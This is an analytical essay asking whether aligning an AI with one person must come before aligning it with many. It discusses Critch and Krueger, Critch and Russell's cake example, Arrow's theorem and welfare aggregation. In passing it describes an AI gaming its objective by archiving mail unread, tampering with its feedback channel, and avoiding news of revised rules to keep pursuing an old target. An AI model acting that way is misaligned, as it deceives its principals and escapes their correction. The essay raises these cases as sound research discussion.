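# Must AI Alignment with One Person Come Before Alignment with Many? Logical, Engineering and Strategic Readings

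## What the claim says and who makes it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. Much of it studies one AI system working for one person. Most AI systems in use work for many people, who want different things, so critics complain that the research leaves out the hard part. A common defence, the *priority claim*, is that researchers have to solve the one-person case before they can solve the case of many. People can mean several things by this claim, and evidence for one meaning may not support another.

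Suppose a firm gives one manager, Ana, an AI assistant that reads mail, keeps a calendar and sends documents. She asks it to send the draft budget to a client by Thursday. The assistant could fail her by, for example, sending an old version, leaving her private comments in the margins, or cancelling her doctor's appointment to make room for a call with the client. If Ana looks at any of these results and says she did not want it, that is usually enough to establish that something went wrong.

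Now the firm moves the assistant to a team of three. Ben wants the budget to go out on Thursday. Chloe wants to hold it back until she has checked the figures. Dev is fine with Thursday as long as his department's salaries are removed first, but Ben thinks that would make the document useless to the client. All three have the same standing in the firm. Even if the assistant predicts perfectly what each of them would approve, following any one person's order means going against someone else's. Someone has to decide what counts as doing well before anyone can judge the assistant's work.

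A *principal* is a person or body on whose behalf an AI system acts. Ana is the only principal in the first case, and Ben, Chloe and Dev are the principals in the second. Economists use the word in the theory of principals and agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that this theory covers cases where one agent acts for several principals with different interests.

The *alignment target* is whatever the designers want the system to serve. For Ana's assistant, it is her wishes. For the team, it could be an *aggregation rule*, which turns several people's preferences into one decision, such as a majority vote. It could also be a procedure, such as putting the disagreement to all three and waiting for an answer, or a set of constraints, such as sending nothing that any of the three has forbidden.

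*Single-principal alignment* means getting an AI system to reliably do what one principal wants. *Multi-principal alignment* means getting an AI system to act properly for several principals whose wishes may conflict. The second definition uses "act properly" instead of "wants" because people who disagree do not jointly want any one thing.

One well-known definition of alignment leaves out this difference. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that by alignment he means "intent alignment", that an AI system is "trying to do what you want it to do". A few sentences later he changes "you" to "we", and his example of failure is a system that works at cross purposes to humanity. The change of pronoun makes no difference for Ana, but it hides the problem for the team, which may have no shared wish to send or hold the budget. Christiano's notion is also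 narrower than single-principal alignment as defined above. An assistant that tries to send the right file but picks the wrong one is intent aligned, but Ana could not call it reliable.

### One or many, on either side

The number of AI systems can vary as well as the number of people. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examined how technical AI research might lower the risk of human extinction, and they sorted the research by both numbers. They describe the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, in which one or more humans want something done and hand responsibility for it to one or more systems. Their labels give the number of humans first, then the number of systems.

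| Humans | AI systems | Critch and Krueger's label | In the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | single/single | Ana and her assistant |
| One | Several | single/multi | Ana with separate assistants for mail, calendar and accounts |
| Several | One | multi/single | Ben, Chloe and Dev sharing one assistant |
| Several | Several | multi/multi | Ben, Chloe and Dev with an assistant each, the assistants settling the team's week among themselves |

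The priority claim is mainly about the step from single/single to multi/single, although its critics often worry about multi/multi as well.

Critch and Krueger also count an institution as a "single human stakeholder" if it is so well organised and united that an AI system can model it as one human, but they leave open when that condition holds. Ana could therefore stand for a whole company, which complicates what "one" means in the priority claim.

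They deliberately chose the word "delegation" over "alignment". They write that it is at least somewhat clear what it means for one AI system to be aligned with one person, but "considerably less clear" what it means with several. For delegation to succeed, on their account, people must be able to understand how the system works and what it will do (comprehension), tell it what they want (instruction), and keep or regain control when the first two fail. They compare this to a chief executive, Alice, delegating to an employee, Bob. Alice needs some idea of how Bob works, a way to explain her wishes to him, and the ability to cancel his building access if he starts to behave erratically.

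When the assistant serves a team instead of Alice, each of these abilities raises a question that did not arise with her. For control, the question is who can stop the assistant. If Chloe can stop it alone, she can make Ben miss his Thursday deadline, but if all three must agree, nobody can stop it quickly.

### The complaint

In a 2022 forum post, *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, Geoffrey Miller complained that alignment researchers often seem to picture either a single user, such as the lone passenger of a self-driving car, or a system that has to suit all 7.8 billion humans so that it does not cause a global catastrophe. Nearly everything that interests a social scientist lies in between, where an AI system serves a group whose members' interests partly overlap and partly conflict. Miller had studied evolutionary psychology for thirty years but described himself as a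 relative newcomer to AI safety, and he thought it at least 70% likely that others had already dealt with his question.

Miller's first example is a household robot that serves a mother, a father, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. His second is an AI adviser to an American platoon near hostile forces. The Pentagon's procurement office may have wanted a system that would make victory likely and limit avoidable casualties. But the system would learn its users' preferences from the lieutenant and the sergeants, who agree about winning and staying alive but differ in their careers, families and appetite for risk. The ordinary soldiers have their own agendas, and thousands of civilians live on the battlefield. The people who buy a system, the people it learns from and the people it affects can be three different groups. Miller ended by asking which of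 them researchers have in mind when they say "aligned": the buyer, the most frequent user, the people whom the system helps or harms most, or whoever the company's lawyers fear most.

Like Miller, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, found that most technical discussion is about one person and one agent. They called for work on "social value alignment", which would align AI systems with a range of voices and perspectives. Several of their examples are machine-learning tools already in use, including racially biased parole recommendations and facial analysis that works worse for women and for non-white people. Such a tool can satisfy the agency that runs it while wronging someone who never gave it instructions.

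The first complaint is that Ben, Chloe and Dev are principals who disagree with each other. The second is that the person who comes up for parole isn't a principal, unless the designers choose a target that takes that person's interests into account. *Governing AI Agents* makes both complaints about "single-single" alignment. It calls such alignment "arguably insufficient" because people have conflicting goals, and argues that putting it first can lead agents to act at the expense of wider social interests even when nobody misuses them.

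According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), an agent usually has more than one principal already, since the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the end user may all have a claim on its behaviour. By that count, Ana's assistant has always had more than one. The firm that bought it may forbid it to send salary data outside, and the company that built it may forbid other things, whatever Ana says. The paper lists technical approaches to such conflicts, including formal models of which principal outranks which, but holds that somebody must also make a normative choice about whose interests take precedence. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) goes further and treats the identity of the principal as changing with context. It also rejects the large-scale alternative in Miller's pair, alignment with "the values of humanity",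 because values that all humans share would have to be so abstract (justice, fairness, welfare) that no designer could use them as working objectives.

### The answer that one comes before many

Critch and Krueger state the priority claim most plainly, though they are among those who think the field is too narrow. They open their chapter on single/single delegation by calling alignment the "first and simplest prerequisite" for safely bringing highly intelligent AI systems into human society. They add that if researchers cannot solve it, more complicated interactions among several humans or several systems are very unlikely to go well.

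Critch and Krueger add in the next sentence of their chapter that if researchers do solve the problem, solutions for many people and many systems may be needed "in short order". They expect that soon after one person can delegate effectively to one powerful system, outsiders will want a share in its control and its makers will have reasons to sell copies. In their preface they also decline to argue for any order of priority among the research directions they describe. So they believe that single-principal alignment is a prerequisite but do not conclude that research on many principals should wait.

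They also suggest why the one-person case drew so much attention. It is conceptually simpler. If an AI system caused human extinction, one could easily say it "did not do what humans would have wanted", which sounds like the one-person failure on a larger scale. Getting a system to do what even one human wants is also still hard in many domains.

The same thought appears in *Alignment of Language Agents*, a paper from the AI company DeepMind about systems that act only by producing text. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) first ask whom such a system should serve: an individual, a group, a company, a country or all of humanity. They then take the individual as "the simplest case" and give three reasons why even that case is difficult.

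The first reason is that it is hard to define or measure what a person wants, so a system may exploit a loophole in the objective it was given. An assistant told to keep Ana's inbox empty could archive her mail unread. The second is that, while pursuing a correct objective, a capable system may pick up harmful secondary ones, such as tampering with the channel people use to give it feedback. If Ana's ratings train the assistant, it may learn to influence them. The third is that both problems may get worse with more capable systems, which find loopholes faster and leave people less time to step in.

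None of this means that the simplest case has to come first. A textbook may begin with it only because it is the easiest to explain. Kenton and colleagues even report a doubt that counts against putting it first. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, their co-author and also the Gabriel of Gabriel and Ghazavi, had questioned whether researchers can do the technical work separately from choosing the target, since the data for one target may be cheaper or more reliable than the data for another.

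One reader of Miller's post replied with a more practical version of the claim, that a reasonable strategy for aligning an AI system with a group would be to align it with a single human and then extend the solution. The reader guessed that the first step holds most of the difficulty, which Miller disputed. The reader was not very confident in the proposal, but supposed that at least some alignment researchers thought the same. Critch and Krueger's "prerequisite" is a condition that must be met for things to go well, whereas the reader's proposal is a plan of work, which could be a bad plan even if Critch and Krueger are right.

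The most forceful recent version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everybody. They answer the critics' question on a page of the book's website, *Aligned to whom?*, where they call it "moot" for now. They argue that nobody can put any particular goals into an AI, so disagreement about which goals would be best does not matter yet, and they would "love to have" the problem of choosing among human values.

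Taken literally, the premise is too strong. An assistant that books a meeting when Ana asks for one has acquired something like a goal from its training, and Ben and Chloe can already disagree about what it should do. Further down the page, Yudkowsky and Soares put the condition more carefully, as knowing how to "precisely and robustly aim a superintelligence". In that form the premise concerns systems far more powerful than an office assistant, so the team's disagreement is not a counterexample. Much of the debate involves systems that differ this widely in power. Critch and Krueger are also thinking mainly of systems powerful enough to endanger humanity, while Miller's household robot and platoon adviser are much closer to products a firm might sell.

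Yudkowsky and Soares differ from the other holders of the claim in two further ways. They think the ability to aim an AI system at anything at all must come first, and they give no special place to a single person's wishes. They also conclude that governments should halt the development of superintelligence, and they fear that the question of whom it should serve makes it look like a prize worth racing for. They add that people can agree on a ban without settling their disagreements, since hardly anyone wants all life on Earth destroyed. That widely shared wish is fairly concrete, which counts against the view that shared human values must be too abstract to be useful.

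Yudkowsky and Soares do have a proposal for the later question, *coherent extrapolated volition*, which would have an AI system look for the points on which people would agree if they knew more and were more the kind of people they wish to be. They would include all living humans. They mention the proposal briefly, to show that they are not dodging the question, and regard arguing about it today as a distraction.

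### What kind of claim it is

Whether the priority claim is true depends on what sort of claim it is. A *conceptual claim* is settled by the meanings of its words and what follows from them. For example, nobody can return a library book before borrowing it, because returning a book means giving back what one has borrowed. An *empirical claim* is one that observation could support or refute. For example, many parents believe that children learn to ride a bicycle sooner if they start on a balance bike, a small bicycle without pedals. Testing this belief requires comparing children who started on one with children who did not.

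Both examples are claims that one thing comes before another. A child who skips the balance bike and rides well within a week is slight evidence against the parents' claim. A person who hands in a book that the library never lent has made a gift, so the claim about returning books is unaffected. Calling alignment with one person a "prerequisite", or saying that it must come first, could refer to either kind of order.

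The priority claim has three readings. The *logical reading* is a conceptual claim that any multi-principal target requires an AI system that can reliably serve some specified target. The *engineering reading* is an empirical claim that researchers must have techniques for one principal before they can develop techniques for many, or that having them first makes the later work much easier. The *strategic reading* is advice, which relies on empirical estimates, that research effort should go to single-principal alignment first.

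## The logical reading: an AI must reliably serve some target

On the logical reading, the dependence of many on one follows from what the words mean. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system that acts properly for several principals serves some alignment target.
2. An AI system that properly serves a target can serve that target reliably.
3. So an AI system that acts properly for several principals can serve some target reliably.

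Suppose Ben, Chloe and Dev settle their disputes by majority vote and the assistant carries out each result. Its target is then the majority's decision. An assistant that misread the vote and sent the right file by luck would not be aligned with the team, so an aligned one must be able to carry out these decisions reliably. It can therefore serve at least one target reliably. The same steps work for any other target, so the argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are.

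No experiment could refute the conclusion. Suppose a researcher reports an assistant that handles a team's disputes properly but cannot serve any target reliably. To know that it handled the disputes properly, she must have compared its behaviour with some standard, such as the votes or the team's later verdicts. If it met that standard consistently, it could serve that standard reliably, which contradicts her report. If it met the standard a few times by chance, she has not found an assistant that acts properly for the team. Any other reported counterexample would fail in the same way, however good or bad AI systems became, so she cannot use the conclusion to predict what her next experiment will show.

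### Required does not mean earlier

One thing can require another without the other having to come first. Neither half of a stone arch can stand without the other, so each half requires the other. If a required thing always had to come first, each half would have to stand before the other did, which is impossible. Masons build both halves over a wooden frame, and when they remove it, the two halves begin to stand at the same moment.

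The team's assistant could come about in a similar way. The firm could train it from the first day on the majority decisions of Ben, Chloe and Dev, without ever having it work for one person alone. As soon as it could carry out those decisions reliably, it would be able to serve some target reliably. This would satisfy the logical argument, although nobody had worked on the one-person case. The argument has no bearing on whether such training would succeed, which is a question about machines.

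A necessary condition need not be the hard part either. The logical argument would be just as valid if any engineer could make a system serve a target and all the difficulty lay in agreeing on the target. In practice, making an AI serve a target may well be difficult. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) calls the alignment of an agent with one human, or with a team in close agreement, "already a very difficult" problem that nobody should ignore. That may be right, but the reason is the state of the available methods, which the logical argument does not depend on.

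People also do not have to work on a necessary condition separately. Speaking French requires making French sounds, and learners usually practise the sounds by speaking. A teacher who forbids conversation until the sounds are perfect has chosen a teaching method, and analysing the word "speaking" will not show that the method is good. The matching view in alignment is that engineers can leave the choice of target until later. Gabriel (2020) questions this view in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* and calls it the "simple thesis".

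### Arrangements that seem to have no target

The second premise, that serving a target properly involves serving it reliably, is close to a definition. A critic would do better to challenge the first premise, that a system acting properly for several people always serves some target. The first premise fails if even one arrangement could serve several people properly without having a target.

On a demanding view, specifying a target means settling every case in advance. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) argues that general principles rarely do this. It cites recent studies of AI training data in which a labeller uses a list of principles to pick the better of two responses. In a substantial portion of cases, the principles conflict or favour neither response, so the labeller has to interpret them. The office assistant would have the same difficulty if it were told to respect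 colleagues' privacy and finish work on time, because those instructions do not tell it what to do about the salaries in the budget.

But Ana's wishes do not settle every case either. She may never have considered whether the assistant should accept an invitation in her name while she is on a plane. If a target had to cover every case in advance, her assistant would have no target, and aligning an AI with one person would be as impossible as aligning it with many. The logical reading therefore needs a looser definition, in which a target is specified if people can tell, in most cases that come up, whether the system has served it.

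A target can also exist without anyone stating it. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) surveys research on aligning AI with social values and finds that papers often leave the target unclear, using words such as "safety" or "fairness" without explaining what the system is supposed to match. This is a fault, but the researchers still trained or tested their systems against something, which a patient reader could often work out.

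Mutual vetoes look more troublesome, because an assistant that may do only what none of the three has forbidden has no goal. The vetoes still serve as a target, since the assistant can violate them, for example by sending the budget after Chloe has vetoed it. But an assistant that is switched off serves this target perfectly, because it never does anything forbidden. If this counts as the ability to serve some target reliably, any inert object has that ability. To require more, the team has to add a task, such as answering every client within a day, and then the vetoes may block every possible answer.

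If people negotiate before an AI system begins work, their agreement becomes its target, even though nobody knew the outcome when the negotiation started. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies this case. Its examples range from a couple buying a household robot to two nations deciding whether to share an extremely powerful AI system. The parties bargain over the system's *policy*, the rule that determines what it will do in every situation. Critch warned that if the bargaining is too difficult, each side will probably get its own machine. There would then be no shared machine, so the question of whose values it should serve would not arise.

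The assistant might instead run the negotiation itself, carrying offers between Ben and Chloe. The outcome is then open, but the assistant must still follow a set procedure. It fails if it misreports an offer or tells Ben the worst terms Chloe would accept. So a negotiation also has a target in the loose sense.

### Alice, Bob and the cake

Critch and Russell's paper is a harder test because it shows that a sensible target for two people can look very unlike one person's wishes. Their example involves two people who disagree about a fact.

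Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0, and neither cares what colour it is. Alice believes there is a 90% chance that the cake will be red and a 10% chance that it will be green, while Bob believes the reverse. They have to choose the robot's policy before the cake arrives.

| The robot's policy | Worth to Alice, by her beliefs | Worth to Bob, by his beliefs |
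|---|---|---|
| Split the cake in half | 20 | 20 |
| Give it all to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| Give it all to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| Give it all to Alice if it is red, to Bob if it is green | 27 | 27 |

The last policy is a bet on the colour. Alice and Bob each expect to win it with probability 0.9, so it is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 to each of them, and both prefer it to an even split. It is also *Pareto optimal*, meaning no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other.

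A designer might try to get this behaviour by giving a robot a single set of beliefs and a fixed weight for each owner's interests. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi seems to support this design. When people share the same beliefs, the Pareto-optimal policies are those that maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, the numbers that measure how much each person values an outcome. The robot would then give Alice's utility a weight of r, between 0 and 1, and Bob's a weight of 1 − r.

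Once this robot has seen the cake, giving it all to Alice scores 30r, giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20. The colour doesn't affect these scores, because neither owner cares about it. The robot will give Alice everything only if 30r is at least 20, which means r is at least 2/3, and it will give Bob everything only if r is at most 1/3. To carry out the bet, it would have to give Alice everything when the cake is red and Bob everything when it is green, and no fixed r allows both.

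Giving the robot a particular belief about the colour does not help. If it thinks red has probability q, the bet scores q × 30r + (1 − q) × 30(1 − r) before the cake arrives. This is an average of the scores for always favouring Alice and always favouring Bob, so it cannot exceed the higher of the two. With equal weights, the bet scores 15 and the even split scores 20.

In a simpler case, half a cake is worth 0.5 and a whole one 1. Each owner, by their own beliefs, then values the bet at 0.9 and an even split at 0.5. A robot with equal weights and one set of beliefs scores every policy in the table at 0.5, so it might pick the bet, but only as one of several tied policies. If the weights are unequal, no policy scores higher than always giving the whole cake to the favoured owner. Both owners strictly prefer the bet to all the alternatives, but the robot doesn't in either case.

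Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal robot must judge how good an action is for each owner by that owner's own beliefs. It must also multiply each owner's weight by the probability that the owner's beliefs gave to what the robot has since observed. If the weights start at 0.5 each and the cake turns out to be red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice everything then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, splitting scores 10, and giving Bob everything scores 1.5. If the cake is green, Alice's and Bob's figures swap. When Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, both weights shrink by the same factor, so their ratio never changes and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

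The robot's behaviour still has a specified target, and Critch and Russell say exactly what it is. The robot acts as if someone had tossed a hidden coin before the cake arrived. If the coin came up heads, Alice's beliefs about the cake are correct and only her share counts. If it came up tails, the same goes for Bob. A red cake is strong evidence of heads, so the robot favours Alice. They prove that a policy is Pareto optimal for two principals exactly when it is the best policy for one combined problem of this kind, with some weighting of the coin. The bet is therefore no counterexample to the first premise. It does refute the idea that serving two people means maximising a fixed compromise between their wishes. (Whether a target of this kind is enough like a person for one-person techniques to carry over is a separate question.)

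The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Alice and Bob must know each other's beliefs and not revise their own in response, though most people would reconsider if they learned that a friend was 90% sure of the opposite. Bob also has to accept that he gets nothing when the cake is red, and Critch and Russell acknowledge that people may not uphold a contract once they have lost its implicit bet. They leave the case where the owners can still interfere with the machine to future work. The theorem also describes what the robot should do, assuming that somebody can build one that does it. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent on this principle and tested it in a simple environment. Critch and Russell hope such methods will make products like office assistant software under a team's joint control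 attractive.

### Targets that change

In the cake example, Alice and Bob fix the policy once. Some philosophers would prefer a target that comes out of a social process. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) reject two common targets for an AI system, which are human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless. They think both are incomplete because neither gives enough guidance to a system that deals with many parties. They also think the usual justification for these targets is of the wrong kind, because it doesn't justify the system's behaviour to the people it affects. They propose that the target should be the principles that a fair process produces. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly proposes principles that come from fair social deliberation and that people actively endorse.

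This proposal has an obvious target, the principles, but the case becomes harder if the process keeps revising them. Suppose Ben, Chloe and Dev meet every month to rewrite the assistant's rules. In March the rules let it send drafts to clients, and in April they don't. An assistant that took the March rules as its final target would have a reason to go on sending drafts, and perhaps to avoid hearing about the April meeting. An assistant whose target was "whatever the latest meeting decided" would stop. Both assistants have a target, but the designers have to choose whether it is the output of the process or the process itself.

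Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, gives reasons to choose the process. He combines three old philosophical difficulties to argue that no fixed set of values, however good, will keep a highly capable and autonomous system aligned. First, facts about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose. A recorded choice might express a deep conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding. Second, some values, such as liberty and equality, may have no common measure, so every set of weights sacrifices something important. Third, an AI system changes the world its designers had in mind when they wrote down the values. In his example, an assistant learns to ask for a user's explicit approval, but years later the user may approve nearly anything because the assistant has built up an emotional rapport. When the designers wrote "obtain consent", nobody needed to distinguish ordinary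 approval from approval that a machine had cultivated.

According to Spizzirri, the known remedy for each difficulty fails because of one of the others. Collecting more data on choices, for instance, does not help if the choices reflect values that cannot be ranked. He concedes that this does not prove that every possible fixed specification must fail, and he thinks fixed ones are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor. He objects to specifications that stop changing in response to the process they govern, not to specification itself, since every government and every human mind works through specifications of some kind. If he is right, systems that serve many people will still need a target, but one that people can revise.

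The same goes for a more speculative proposal, *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026). It rejects both a final morality written down ahead of time and unconditional obedience to a particular principal. It instead recommends a constitutional mechanism that would protect the people and institutions needed for moral thinking to continue, and guarantee a minimum of welfare to every being that already matters morally. The essay describes this mechanism as an alignment target, although its main purpose is to avoid settling what is good.

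### No unique, stable target

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, comes closest to denying that there is any target to serve. He argues that human values do not define a "unique, static alignment target", and he separates three problems. The normative problem is deciding what the target should be when people's values conflict. The epistemic problem is finding out what people want and what an action will lead to. For example, a system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds may be doing harmless work until a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar binding. The dynamic problem is that values change, sometimes as a result of the AI system's own behaviour, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". People who spend years working with AI agents, for example, may come to accept that such agents act on their own, and would then judge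 the agents by a different standard.

The normative problem is worse for a team than for Ana, but the other two affect her as well. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect evidence from psychology and economics that one person's preferences are neither single nor fixed. People want things at several levels, from a moment's comfort to lifelong values, and these can conflict. People are also more likely to choose a medical treatment when told its survival rate rather than its death rate, though both give the same information, so the wording of a question can change what Ana says she wants. Kanwal and Tran conclude that alignment should govern how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, under constraints such as protection against manipulation. If alignment required a unique and stable target, single-principal alignment would be impossible too, and it could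 not come first as the priority claim requires.

But the logical argument only requires some target, and Großmann accepts that people can specify one for narrow tasks, such as a list of approved actions. He also thinks people should judge alignment against a target they fixed beforehand, because a critic who judged only by results could have to call a system misaligned after the fact. Suppose an AI system in 2000 had invented the transformer, the design on which today's language models rest. People at the time could reasonably have called the system aligned, but that critic would have to reverse the verdict if transformers later led to severe harm. Großmann replies to Gabriel and Keeling that their proposal is more plausible than a single correct set of values but moves the problem, since somebody now has to define a fair process. He is probably right, but that definition would itself specify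 a target, so his reply shows how hard the choice is without threatening the first premise.

Großmann next argues that even if people fix a target, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will satisfy it in every situation. He cites a proof by Ayushi Agarwal that, for AI systems able to carry out any computation, no procedure can always decide whether a system meets a given alignment requirement on every possible input. If "reliably" meant "with a guarantee for every input", the logical argument would imply that hardly any system could be aligned with many people, and alignment with a single principal would fail by the same standard. Großmann grants that such worst-case results do not rule out success in restricted settings. An everyday standard of reliability avoids this problem, but it has to become stricter as use grows, because even rare failures happen often when millions of people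 use a system.

Großmann also argues that serving a target is not enough. He cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues, who built multi-agent organisations from models already trained on a written set of ethical principles. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively than single systems did but performed worse by the ethical criteria. He admits that neither this study nor the others he cites establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so the experiment is weak evidence that aligned agents can form a misaligned organisation. The logical argument does not rule out that possibility, because it concerns only what alignment with many requires.

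### An AI that fits in

Under the last arrangement, which some researchers favour, AI systems would fit into a society by behaving appropriately instead of pursuing a goal on its behalf. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* attributes the harm AI systems cause to behaviour that is inappropriate in its context. In reply to readers, the paper adds that this harm will grow massively as people give AI systems more authority to make decisions, and that the moderation of today's chatbots already offers useful lessons for governing AI.

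The target an AI serves can be a body of norms. A lodger has no objective for the house, but if he plays the trumpet at midnight, everyone can tell he has broken its norms. An office assistant that puts a joke into a letter of condolence fails in the same way. No designer wrote these norms, they differ from one office to the next, and people keep changing them, but a system can still serve or breach them.

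Norms don't cover every situation. An office may have no custom about whether an assistant should mention that it overheard two colleagues arguing. It is then doubtful that the assistant has a target to serve, but equally doubtful that there is a proper way for it to act. To give a counterexample, the critic needs a case in which the system acts properly but serves no target.

If "target" is defined broadly enough, an AI cannot act properly for people without serving some target. If some ways of behaving would count as failing the people involved, then whatever separates failure from success is a target in this sense, whether it is a vote, a veto, a hidden coin or a custom. If no behavior would count as failing them, nobody can claim that the system acts properly for them. Under this definition, the first premise is safe, and so is the logical reading.

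The broad standard makes the first premise safe but leaves it with almost no content. A vending machine has customers who want different things, and it reliably serves a target, which is to hand over the snack whose button the customer pressed. By the broad standard, it already meets the condition for serving many people. *How to specify an alignment target* avoids this problem by counting only what developers make explicit, because without some limit "the entire alignment process is part of the target". Under that narrower meaning the first premise is no longer safe, since the lodger's good manners were never explicit.

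A defender of the priority claim could reply that the relevant ability is making a powerful system serve whatever target its makers choose. Yudkowsky and Soares mean something like this when they write about aiming a superintelligence. This is a much stronger condition, and the two premises do not establish it. A system could reliably serve the majority votes of Ben, Chloe and Dev and be useless for any other purpose, just as the vending machine can only sell snacks.

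## One target is not the same as one person

The logical argument shows that an AI system has to serve some target, but people who make the priority claim usually have a human being in mind. They can run together two statements:

- *The target claim*: an AI system that acts properly for a group can reliably serve some specified target.
- *The person claim*: an AI system that acts properly for a group can reliably serve each member of the group alone.

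The logical argument supports only the target claim. Ana's case would logically come before the team's only if the person claim were also true.

Nobody can make an AI system serve many people without being able to make it serve some target reliably, but that target need not be one person. Someone might argue that researchers have to start with one person because, at present, nobody can reliably make a system do what even one person wants. That argument relies on the word "even", which suggests that one person's wishes are the least demanding target. But one person's wishes aren't always easier to serve than a group's decision. For example, someone who can't guess what a stranger wants for lunch can still count hands when twenty strangers vote on a restaurant.

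The word "single" is ambiguous in the same way. For Critch and Krueger, a "single human stakeholder" can be a united institution as well as a human being. If the team counts as a single stakeholder once it has adopted majority voting, then serving a single stakeholder does come first, but this only restates the target claim and gives no reason to work on Ana's assistant before the team's. If "single" means one human being, the claim does give such a reason, but it needs separate support.

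A single counterexample would refute the person claim: a system that acts properly for a group and could not, as it stands, serve a member alone. (The words "as it stands" matter, because a locksmith can turn almost any lock into a different one.)

### Four ways to serve a group

Ben and Chloe share a safe that opens only when both turn their keys. Some banks protect their vaults this way so that no employee can empty one alone. The safe's target is a rule, to open when both owners consent and otherwise stay shut. If Ben wants something while Chloe is on holiday, a good safe won't open for him. They bought it because it can't serve either owner alone.

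An AI system can work on the same principle. Critch and Krueger suggest that the simplest way to share control of a computer system may be to require passwords from several users before it will run. They imagine two institutes, Alpha and Beta. Alpha worries about the risks Beta might take with a new AI technology, so it gives Beta some control over how Alpha uses the technology and gets the same control over Beta in return. If either institute could still run its system alone, the exchange would be worthless. They also warn that owners may block a shared system so often that it is no longer worth sharing.

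A defender of the person claim may correctly object that a useful AI system has to do more than stay locked. An assistant that drafts contracts and sends them only when Ben and Chloe have both approved must write well and recognise an approval. Engineers might learn to build those skills by working with one user. But this assistant doesn't have to take one owner's side against the other. Ana's assistant, by contrast, has to take her side when a client pressures it. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tests this kind of loyalty in 13 leading models.

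A vote counter needs a little more from each member than a safe does, because it has to read Ben's ballot correctly. It does not need to take into account why he voted as he did or whether the result will be good for him. If Ben misreads the question and votes against his own interests, the counter works correctly when it records his mark, and "correcting" his ballot would cause a scandal. But if Ana types the name of the wrong file, her assistant fails by sending that file, because she didn't want it sent.

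So the counter only has to read a signal that someone gives on purpose, which is probably the easiest part of the one-person problem. Sometimes this is not enough. Suppose the three colleagues rank the budget options as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Send it in full on Thursday | Send it without salaries | Hold it |
| Chloe | Hold it | Send it in full on Thursday | Send it without salaries |
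| Dev | Send it without salaries | Hold it | Send it in full on Thursday |

Ben would rather send a useless document on time than miss the deadline. Chloe thinks that an unchecked budget should at least be complete, and Dev would rather wait than disclose the salaries. Ben and Chloe prefer sending the full budget to sending it without salaries. Ben and Dev prefer sending it without salaries to holding it, and Chloe and Dev prefer holding it to sending it in full. Whichever option the assistant chooses, two of the three prefer the same alternative. Their preferences are already known exactly, so learning them better can't remove the cycle.

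The economist Kenneth Arrow studied the general question behind this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes as what procedures there are for deriving a collective ordering from individual preferences. He proved that with three or more options and only people's rankings to use, no procedure can always meet three modest conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too; the group's ranking of two options must depend only on how its members rank those two; and no one member may dictate the result. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), a paper on controlling systems that affect many parties, attributes this limit to how little information rankings carry. More rules become possible once someone can compare people, for example by judging that Ben is worse off than Chloe or gains more from a change than she does.

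A target that sums everyone's welfare requires comparing the size of different people's gains and losses. Suppose that sending the full budget, compared with holding it, makes Ben better off by 6 units, Chloe worse off by 4 and Dev worse off by 1. Two of the three would vote to hold it, but the total is 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, so an assistant that maximises the sum will send it. If Ben's real gain is only 4, the total is −1, and the assistant has made the wrong choice because it misjudged one person's gain by two units.

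The assistant therefore faces part of the one-person problem again, because it has to estimate what Ben wants and how much he wants it, just as an assistant of his own might. Ben can also gain by exaggerating, a difficulty that Ana's assistant is largely spared. Critch and Krueger hope for systems in which people do not regret telling the truth, and they point to a type of auction in which honest bidders do not regret their bids.

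Critch and Krueger also think that a system serving a committee may need to model its members even when nobody is adding up their welfare. Committees leave details out of their instructions, and the system might have to fill them in by imagining what the members would decide in a much longer meeting. Electing a spokesperson may not help, since understanding the spokesperson can require a model of the committee that directs them. Critch and Krueger accept that such modelling may be unnecessary, as it sometimes is with one person.

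The welfare sum is the case that best supports the person claim. If the assistant has a good estimate of Ben's wants, its designers could give him an assistant of his own by dropping Chloe and Dev from the sum. But the total can be right even when the estimates for each person are wrong, because the errors can cancel out.

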